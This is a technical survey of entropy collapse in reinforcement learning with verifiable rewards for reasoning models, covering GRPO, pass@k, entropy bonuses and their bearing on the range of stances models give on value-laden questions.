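# Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning of reasoning models, its fixes, and the breadth of answers to value-laden questions

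## Background: training on checkable answers, entropy, and what breadth means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, typically go through a stage of RLVR.

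As a side effect of this method, the model's choice of each next word becomes nearly certain within the first few hundred updates. Researchers call this fall in uncertainty *entropy collapse*. They have proposed many remedies, nearly all meant to raise scores on mathematics and code. It is a separate question whether those remedies also leave a model able to give a range of defensible answers on moral or political issues.

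### How a model writes and how RLVR grades it

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The sampling program draws one token from that distribution and appends it, and the model computes the next distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

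$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and in work on reasoning models "the policy" means the model. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce different responses, and one unusual token early on can change the rest of the response.

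Post-training is the training that follows the initial phase of next-token prediction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Preference training often uses a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to score responses, though some methods learn from the comparisons directly. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented post-training recipe, introduced the name RLVR for a simpler method in which a deterministic function replaces the reward model and gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. That recipe used RLVR as a small finishing stage, on roughly 10,000 prompts by Lambert's count. The Chinese company DeepSeek then made RLVR the main part of post-training for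 its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes the field as having generally moved from learned preferences to checkable answers since then.

Programs can check a little more than sums with known results. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists matching against a reference answer, running code against unit tests, and testing whether the output obeys a formatting constraint. A program can confirm that an essay on abortion has four paragraphs, but it has no reference answer for the essay's conclusion.

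### From marks to an update

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the other responses to the same prompt as the yardstick. (*DeepSeekMath* still scored its responses with a learned reward model; the pairing with 0/1 marks came later.)

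For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses from the current model. The checker gives response $i$ a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes an *advantage*, which measures how much better that response scored than the group average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma_R$ is their standard deviation.

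If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct response gets an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token has the same advantage as the response it belongs to, so the update raises the probability of all the tokens in the two correct responses, including any sloppy steps, and lowers the probability of all the tokens in the other six.

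Mroueh puts the same thing in closed form. If $p$ is the share of correct responses, a correct one gets $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For groups of eight this gives:

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training therefore pushes the model strongly toward a rare success and strongly away from a rare failure. If all eight responses get the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to learning from reward. Some trainers discard such prompts.

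*Structure Over Scale* (2026) still states the advantage in this form, with a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. One variant drops the division by the standard deviation, which would leave advantages of +0.75 and −0.25 in the example. Lambert notes that this removes a bias towards prompts where nearly all responses get the same mark, but weakens the signal from hard problems that only one or two attempts solve. Other papers use rewards of +1 and −1, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages.

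The formula does not reward variety. Two correct responses get +1.73 each whether they solve the problem by entirely different methods or nearly copy each other.

The advantages then enter an objective that the trainer maximises. In its symmetric form it is

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

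$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the copy of the model that wrote the responses, $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio between a token's new and old probability, and clip holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Repeated steps on one batch of responses can push the policy so far that performance falls apart. Clipping guards against this by removing the incentive to move a token's probability further than a fraction $\varepsilon$ from its old value.

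With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token starts at probability 0.50, raising its probability above 0.60 in a correct response, or lowering it below 0.40 in a wrong one, no longer improves the training objective. Updates to other tokens can still move the probability past these limits. At the first step on a fresh batch every ratio is 1, so clipping matters only from the second step on. Clipping comes from PPO. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without any limit averaged −0.39, because one task went badly wrong, and training with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Later work on language models sets the upper and lower limits separately.

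The original GRPO objective also subtracts a *reference KL penalty*, which grows as the trained model's distribution moves away from that of a fixed earlier model. Many RLVR experiments leave it out. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical set-up, with the penalty's weight set to zero by default, eight responses per prompt and $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

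### Policy entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. For the next token after a given context $s$, it is

$$H(s) = -\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

with the sum running over all tokens $a$ in the vocabulary. The natural logarithm gives a result in units known as nats. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is $0.99 \times 0.01005 + 0.01 \times 4.605 \approx 0.056$ nats. Two independent draws from the even distribution differ half the time, and two draws from the lopsided one differ about once in fifty.

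*Policy entropy* is the average of $H(s)$ over the positions in the model's own sampled responses. Cui and colleagues average within each response first and then across prompts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pools all the tokens, so longer responses count more. Both methods reduce thousands of small choices, from whether to try induction to where to put a comma, to one number.

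Entropy collapse is the rapid fall of entropy towards zero during RLVR, which Cui and colleagues observed in every run where they did nothing to prevent it. A model that has stopped varying its attempts will not find solutions it does not already favour. Hao and colleagues add that the attempts in a group become more alike, so their advantages distinguish between them less and training stalls. *Diversity collapse* is a loss of variety among whole responses, judged by what they mean or by how often a large set of samples contains a success. It often occurs alongside entropy collapse but is distinct from it, because entropy is calculated from token probabilities.

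### Pass@k

The standard way to see whether variety pays is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that most later work uses. Sample $n$ responses to a problem, with $n \ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

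then average over problems. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of $k$ responses contains only failures. With the earlier group of eight responses and two successes, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. Plugging the observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ looks more natural, but Chen and colleagues show that it gives a biased estimate; here it would yield 0.68. Their own evaluations took 200 samples per problem, for $k$ up to 100. The formula also assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) finds violated where evaluators count the test cases of a single program as if they were separate attempts.

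Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8 percent with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100. The best sampling temperature depended on $k$. For one mid-sized model it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature flattens the token distribution and so gives more diverse attempts, only one of which has to work. Diversity is useful here only as a way to find a program that passes, since the tests filter out the failures. Researchers have since used pass@k as a training objective as well as a metric.

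### Questions without an answer key

A different kind of question is, for example, whether the law should allow a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill adult who asks for it. Some people say yes because the choice belongs to the patient. Others say no because killing is wrong whatever the patient wants, or because a legal option would put pressure on the old and the poor. This is a *value-laden question* because informed people can agree on every medical fact and still disagree about the answer. A response's *stance* is the position it takes on such a question, regardless of its wording.

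*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. A *correct* answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept. A *reasonable* answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of a significant part of the population. RLVR in its usual form needs correct answers, such as those in mathematics, whereas a value-laden question has only reasonable ones, usually several.

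Measuring stances requires crude sorting. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a language model to label each response to a yes-or-no question as yes, no, both or other. The labels can show whether a hundred samples all take the same side. But the two objections to assisted dying would get the same label, though they rest on different values and would support different laws. A count of labels is therefore better read as a lower bound on the variety of the responses.

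*Breadth*, the range of stances a model gives, can take three forms, and Sorensen and colleagues define each of them.

Overton pluralism is breadth within a single answer. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model answers the question on assisted dying by presenting all the reasonable positions together. Someone has to decide which positions count as reasonable, and a poor choice produces false balance. The answer also has to be long enough to include them all. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that ordinary alignment training is compatible with this form of pluralism, because longer conversational answers typically contain a few perspectives already.

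Distributional pluralism is breadth across repeated samples, with the model giving each answer about as often as some reference population would. If 70 percent of a country's adults favoured legal assisted dying, about 70 of 100 fresh samples should favour it too. Researchers test this by comparing the model's answers with survey results. They must first choose a population, and there is no obvious choice for a general-purpose assistant. A model that matches public opinion also reproduces the harmful views in it, in the same proportion.

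Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to take a stance on request. When asked to argue as a utilitarian or as a Catholic theologian, the model gives an answer that follows from that view. It may caricature the view instead, and again somebody has to decide which perspectives are available.

A model can have one of these kinds of pluralism and lack another. A model that writes the same even-handed essay every time is Overton-pluralistic, but a hundred samples would show no spread of stances, and its policy entropy on that prompt could be close to zero. A model that always favours legalisation by default might still argue the opposing case well when asked. Narrowing the token distribution threatens distributional pluralism most directly, but its effect on the other two is harder to predict from first principles.

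Early evidence suggests that post-training narrows answers in this distributional sense. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with human answers, before and after alignment training, using Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions match. The distance from US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma. It rose in nearly all the pairs compared. But these models had been fine-tuned on examples or trained on preferences, so the result gives reason to suspect that RLVR also narrows answers but doesn't measure its effect.

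GRPO does not require a single right answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) keeps the group sampling, the advantage and the clipping, but rewards each response for covering many distinct perspectives. The remedies for entropy collapse mostly keep the correctness reward and change how the update treats the token distribution. They might also help with contested questions, since the same parameters produce the answer to an integral and the answer on assisted dying. But they might not, because the training prompts are mathematics and code, and different ways of solving an integral are not different positions on an issue. The remedies were built to find more correct solutions, and the question is whether they also keep more stances.

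## How far entropy falls, and why the update lowers it

Cui and colleagues ran RLVR on 11 open base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tracked entropy and accuracy during training. On average, 73 percent of the drop in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, a third of the way through, the shares were 94 and 93 percent.

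The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) and were trained on mathematics or code, with easier problems for weaker models. In every run, accuracy on held-out problems rose sharply while entropy fell, then levelled off as entropy neared zero.

Entropy also falls on kinds of text the model doesn't train on. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy declined on both prompts and responses. It also fell on prompts from outside the training domain, though more slowly than on prompts from inside it.

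### A curve that links entropy to accuracy

For each model, Cui and colleagues plotted validation accuracy $R$ against policy entropy $H$. The points lay close to a curve with only two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Accuracy rises as entropy falls, and since entropy cannot go below zero, accuracy has a ceiling at $R = b - a$. With the made-up values $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.65$, the ceiling is 0.45. The formula gives an accuracy of about 0.11 at 1 nat, 0.32 at 0.5 nats and 0.43 at 0.1 nats, so a model at 0.1 nats can gain only two more percentage points. Accuracy levels off because there is almost no entropy left to lose. The curve itself hardly bends at this end, with a slope of $-0.33$ at 0.5 nats and $-0.2$ at zero.

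Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Three different RL algorithms produced the same curve, and the constants changed smoothly with model size. They concluded that $a$ and $b$ reflect the model and its training data and hardly depend on the choice of algorithm.

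Cui and colleagues don't present the formula as universal. Other groups had seen different entropy patterns when they started from other models or trained on responses that the model had not written itself. The formula also describes only runs in which nobody intervened to control entropy. When Cui and colleagues kept entropy high, they found no relationship between its level and the model's accuracy, which fits poorly with their picture of a model trading entropy for reward at a fixed rate. It may be safer to read the curve as showing that the same updates raise reward and lower entropy, and to ask what in the update lowers entropy.

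### Deriving the fall

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL post-training, describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successes narrows the distribution, the narrower model finds fewer new successes, and further training narrows it again. This description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why a correct response can lose probability when the checker has rewarded it. Cui and colleagues explain this with a formula adapted from a derivation by Jiacai Liu.

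The network does not output probabilities directly. It gives each option $a$ a raw score $z_a$, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. Write $\overline{\Delta z} = \sum_b \pi_b\,\Delta z_b$ for the average change, weighted by probability. Differentiating the softmax gives

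$$\Delta \pi_a \approx \pi_a\,(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z})$$

An option therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, and it loses probability if its logit rises by less.

The first-order change in entropy is $-\sum_a \Delta\pi_a \ln \pi_a - \sum_a \Delta \pi_a$, and the last sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Putting in the expression for $\Delta\pi_a$ leaves

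$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\Delta z_a - \overline{\Delta z})\,\ln \pi_a = -\,\text{Cov}(\ln \pi,\ \Delta z)$$

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the logits of already likely options rise most. If the update mainly raises the logits of unlikely options, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

So far this holds for any small update to a softmax. What RL adds is a particular $\Delta z$. The expected reward is $J = \sum_a \pi_a R_a$, and its derivative with respect to $z_a$ is $\pi_a(R_a - J)$. The bracket is the advantage $A_a$. Policy gradient, the family of methods that GRPO belongs to, moves each logit along this derivative with a learning rate $\eta$:

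$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\pi_a A_a \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\ln \pi,\ \pi A)$$

The factor $\pi_a$ comes from sampling. If the model samples one response twice as often as another and both have the same advantage, the more common one gets twice as many updates.

### Two correct responses and one wrong one

Suppose a model can solve a quadratic equation in three ways. With probability 0.6 it factors the expression and gets the right roots, with probability 0.3 it completes the square and gets the same roots, and with probability 0.1 it makes a sign error. The checker gives 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, which makes the advantages 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, here 0.3, but that only enlarges the step.) With a learning rate of 1, one policy-gradient step gives:

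| Response | Old probability | Advantage | Logit change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, correct | 0.600 | +0.1 | +0.06 | 0.614 |
| Completing the square, correct | 0.300 | +0.1 | +0.03 | 0.298 |
| Sign error, wrong | 0.100 | −0.9 | −0.09 | 0.088 |

Completing the square has lost ground. Its logit rose by 0.03, but the average logit rose by 0.036.

Entropy falls from 0.898 to 0.874 nats, a drop of 0.0237, close to the 0.0238 that the covariance formula predicts. About three quarters of the covariance comes from the sign error, an already unlikely response that the update made even less likely. That part of the lost entropy is not worth restoring. After one step, the shift in probability between the two correct methods contributes very little to the total.

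The effect accumulates, though. After roughly 60 such steps, the sign error has fallen to 1 percent, while factoring is at about 79 percent and completing the square at about 20. The ratio between the two correct methods has grown from 2:1 to 4:1, though the checker scored them identically throughout. The gap keeps widening, more and more slowly, as long as any error remains to drive the updates. With small enough steps and unlimited training, the share of factoring would approach 100 percent.

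*Natural policy gradient*, a variant of the same method, avoids the tilt. It limits how far each step moves the output distribution, whereas ordinary policy gradient limits how far each step moves the parameters. For a softmax, this cancels the factor $\pi_a$, so the logit change becomes $\eta A_a$. Both correct logits then rise by 0.1, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and keep their two-to-one ratio. The new probabilities are 0.640, 0.320 and 0.039.

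Entropy drops further than before, to 0.777 nats, because one step has removed more than half of the error. The formula predicts a fall of 0.140 nats, but the actual fall is 0.121, because the formula is a first-order approximation and this step is bigger. If training went on, the model would settle at factoring two thirds of the time and completing the square one third of the time. The remaining 0.637 nats would all be variety among correct responses. So the method that lowers entropy faster in the first step is the one that keeps both solutions, which is a reason not to treat entropy as a measure of useful variety. Cui and colleagues note that trainers of language models rarely use natural policy gradient because the second-order calculation takes too long.

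The same arithmetic applies outside mathematics. If a reward scored two stances on assisted dying equally and another answer lower, ordinary policy gradient would still shift the model towards whichever of the two stances it already gave more often.

### How well the formula fits real training

The derivation assumes that every logit in every context has its own parameter. In a real network, all contexts share parameters, so an update for one changes others. The derivation also averages over every response the model might write, whereas training samples them in groups of perhaps eight. A correct method with a probability of 0.05 is missing from about two-thirds of these groups ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), where it gets no reward.

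Cui and colleagues checked the formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, making each update on fresh responses so that clipping played no part. They treated each whole response as a single option and computed the covariance within each group. The covariance and the fall in entropy at each step followed very similar curves, large at first and then shrinking. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easy prompts, where the responses the model favours are usually right, and lower on hard ones.

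Tokens contribute very unequally to the fall in entropy. In the first training step, the average covariance over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02 percent averaged 5.65. Cui and colleagues designed two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, to restrain these high-covariance tokens.

Hao and colleagues dispute that the covariance picks out the right tokens. They measured how entropy changed at each position during GRPO training of three models and compared it with the covariance estimate. The correlation was between roughly zero and 0.05. They attribute this to the estimate's assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch, which is seldom true. Their own estimate had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.42, much better but still far from exact. The covariance formula explains why average entropy falls, but in these tests it was close to useless for predicting the change at a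 single token.

Their estimate depends on the advantage, the token's probability, the entropy at that position and whether clipping has removed the token from the update. The direction of the change depends on a threshold probability, $e^{-H}$, which is $e^{-0.898} \approx 0.41$ in the quadratic example.

| | Token likelier than the threshold | Token less likely than the threshold |
|---|---|---|
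| In a correct response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

Entropy rises when training rewards an unlikely success or punishes a confident mistake. But most of the tokens a model samples are likely ones, and rewarding those lowers entropy, so rewarding correct responses lowers it overall. Entropy collapsed quickly when Hao and colleagues trained only on correct responses, and stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

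### Many attempts and the base model

Accuracy on a single attempt rises as entropy collapses, but accuracy over many attempts can fall below the base model's. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the main debate about this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared trained models with their base models at the same number of attempts, $k$. The trained models had the higher pass@k at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Base models also overtook trained ones in code and visual reasoning.

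Yue and colleagues also followed one training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell steadily. A base model could already solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find some solutions it could already reach, but makes it lose others.

A base model given hundreds of tries may simply guess the right final number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working for the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. The pattern was the same in code, where unit tests leave little room for lucky guesses. They have weaker evidence that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. The base model gave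 high probability to the trained model's responses, but they tested this on only two competition problems, with 16 responses each.

In one experiment, they raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lost entropy explains only part of the narrowing.

The quadratic example suggests why raising the sampling temperature does so little. After 60 steps, the split was 79 and 20 percent for the two correct methods and 1 percent for the sign error. A temperature high enough to restore the two-to-one ratio between the correct methods would also raise the sign error to about 7 percent, because temperature acts on right and wrong responses alike. A response of several thousand tokens has many places where such errors can occur.

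Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reviewed both sides of the argument over whether RLVR only sharpens the base model. The evidence they cite against this view includes long training runs with a KL penalty and periodic resets, which produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, and work that gives extra reward to unlikely correct responses. They also criticize many papers for giving the trained model more samples than the base model, since some gains shrink or vanish when the two get equal budgets.

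*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that more severe entropy collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning a wider gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Tu and colleagues found a more mixed picture on factual questions. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with RL had a calibration error of 0.684, against 0.598 for an ordinary instruction-following model of the same size. But a model trained only to imitate another model's reasoning had an error of 0.692, so RL was probably not the cause. For DeepSeek's much larger models, the error was lower after RL, at 0.317 against 0.496. These comparisons are between finished models that differ in several ways, and it is less certain that RLVR causes overconfidence than that it causes the loss at large $k$.

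### Training past the point of use

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the loss at large $k$ but dispute what Yue and colleagues inferred from it. Suppose one response in eight to a training problem is correct, and take 1/8 as the model's chance of success. Then pass@256 on that problem is $1-(7/8)^{256}$, which differs from 1 by about $10^{-15}$. Further updates on the problem can raise pass@1 but can't meaningfully raise pass@256, and they can still concentrate the distribution. Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this *overtraining*, and most updates in an ordinary run are of this kind.

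When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 epochs on about 7,500 competition problems, the share of training weight on problems it solved seven or eight times out of eight rose from 16 to 64 percent. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

Chen and colleagues then counted the problems that the model had gained or lost the ability to solve during training. Across three held-out benchmarks, the base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 problems and solved 711 at least once. By the end of training, the model could solve 38 of the 265 but could no longer solve 152 of the 711. Chen and colleagues conclude that RLVR does teach the model to solve new problems, but that a larger number of losses hides the gains. On this view, a model can learn to solve new problems even while its total at $k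 = 256$ falls.

The losses are better established than the gains. A problem with a tiny chance of success may yield no correct responses in one batch of 256 and one correct response in the next, even if the model hasn't changed. By the paper's own calculation, a change is unlikely to be due to chance only if a problem goes from no correct responses to at least five, or the reverse. Only 3 of the 38 gains meet that threshold, compared with 32 of the 152 losses.

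Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they updated the model only on problems where all eight responses had failed. Such a group has no success to reward, so the update only makes the sampled mistakes less likely. Standard GRPO would get no learning signal from these groups, so the advantage has to be computed differently. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks they tested. Restricting updates to problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the drop grew as the success rate increased.

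The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, uses the eight responses to estimate how much a problem could still add to pass@k and weights it accordingly, down to zero for problems that are as good as solved. When this was combined with a reduced weight on correct responses, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks. Stopping after five passes also recovered part of the loss. The combined method gave up some single-attempt accuracy. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, its pass@1 was 37.1 percent, against 39.6 with GRPO. These results come from one training set and 7-billion-parameter models, with one run per method.

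The saturation calculation shows that further updates on a solved problem don't improve pass@256, but it doesn't explain why they would do harm. The 152 lost problems were held out, so no update trained on them directly. The concentration must therefore have spread from the training problems to others through the shared parameters. How far it spreads matters a good deal for questions outside mathematics.

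### Lowering entropy on purpose

Lowering a model's entropy can by itself raise accuracy, so falling entropy is not simply damage. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved models' accuracy by training them only to lower their entropy. In one version, they kept the RL machinery but replaced the checker with a reward equal to the negative of the response's entropy, summed over its tokens. The model got a higher reward for being more certain, with no information about whether its answer was right. On 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, this matched or beat GRPO on most mathematics and coding benchmarks, although GRPO used 60,000 labelled examples.

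The method relies on the model being right more often when it is confident. Its most probable answer then tends to be correct, so making that answer more probable raises the average score. Cui and colleagues similarly argue that the covariance is high early in ordinary RLVR because the model's confident answers tend to be correct, so training can safely reinforce them.

Other papers report similar gains. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* lowers semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty over the meaning of sampled answers rather than their wording. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7 to 51.6 percent without any labels. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* gets substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten gradient steps. Its experiments include a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from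 scratch on data cleaned of the test questions, to rule out the possibility that the model had seen them before.

Some of the improvement may have little to do with reasoning. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) finds gains across several model families, but the largest are in Qwen's mathematics models, which began at or near zero because they often failed to follow instructions. A model can score higher by learning to put its answer where the grader checks for it, without reasoning any better. Raising entropy can also help. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang investigates an earlier finding that one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improved by 27.4 percent on a standard mathematics test when its only training signal was a reward for higher entropy. If raising and lowering entropy both help such closely related models, entropy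 is unlikely to be the whole cause. Agarwal and colleagues add that training on higher entropy alone eventually breaks the model, whereas their own runs converged.

Later work casts doubt on how long that convergence lasts. Agarwal and colleagues stopped their RL runs early, using scores on a validation set. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs and finds that all of them eventually collapse, however carefully one tunes the settings. They fail in different ways. A reward for the total probability of a response makes the model's answers too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. A reward for low average entropy can encourage padding, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and lower the average.

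*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) shows the danger in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. In the runs that collapse, the reward the system assigns itself climbs to 0.999 while its true accuracy falls from 0.80 to 0.50. RLVR uses an outside checker to prevent this failure. A model trained this way can still lose correct responses one by one, as in the quadratic example, because the checker rewards any correct response, even when only one kind remains.

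So answers can improve as entropy falls, and in mathematics they improve partly because it falls. The benefit depends on a model's more confident answers being more likely to be correct, and Agarwal and colleagues name human values as an area where they are not. They tested their method on individualistic value reasoning, where a model has to reason about a particular person's values. Qwen2.5 did badly at this without labelled training data, and minimising entropy did not help. They also found smaller gains in mathematics for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because it was weaker at the task to begin with. On a question such as assisted dying, a model's most likely stance may be the one that appeared most often in its training text, and raising its probability does not make it better supported than the others.

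## Entropy bonuses, KL penalties and limits on selected tokens

The most direct remedy for entropy collapse is to reward uncertainty itself. An *entropy bonus* subtracts a multiple of the policy entropy from the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = L - \alpha\,H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary loss, the negative of the GRPO objective, and the coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Entropy bonuses are standard in reinforcement learning for robots and games, but with language models the result depends heavily on the coefficient. Cui and colleagues found that the bonus had little influence on entropy at 0.0001 and 0.001, and that entropy exploded at 0.01. At 0.005 entropy held steady, but the model did no better than the baselines.

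The safe range also varies between set-ups. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, a coefficient of 0.001 eased the entropy collapse of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but 0.002 made entropy keep climbing late in training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, used 0.01 on the same model. Entropy surged after about 400 steps, and the responses became much longer. The best checkpoint from that run still averaged 47.8 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 45.5 for GRPO. But its pass@32 on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, was 50.1 percent, against 59.8 for GRPO. So the bonus improved the average attempt but lowered the chance that at least one of 32 attempts would succeed, which exploration is meant to raise.

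An adaptive entropy bonus avoids having to guess the coefficient. It applies only while entropy is below a chosen threshold, and its coefficient grows a little after each step below the threshold and shrinks after each step above it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* tested this with the threshold set to the model's entropy before training, 0.366 nats. Entropy dropped, recovered and then stayed near the threshold while accuracy kept rising. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4 percent, compared with 45.0 for GRPO, and pass@64 was 73.8, compared with 71.3. A model can therefore improve while its entropy stays near the starting level, though the gain on single attempts is small.

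### Where the extra probability goes

The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's logit is $-\pi_a(\ln \pi_a + H)$, which is positive whenever the token's probability is below $e^{-H}$. The entropy bonus therefore raises the logit of every token below that threshold, whether or not the token makes sense in context. The bonus is largest when all tokens are equally likely.

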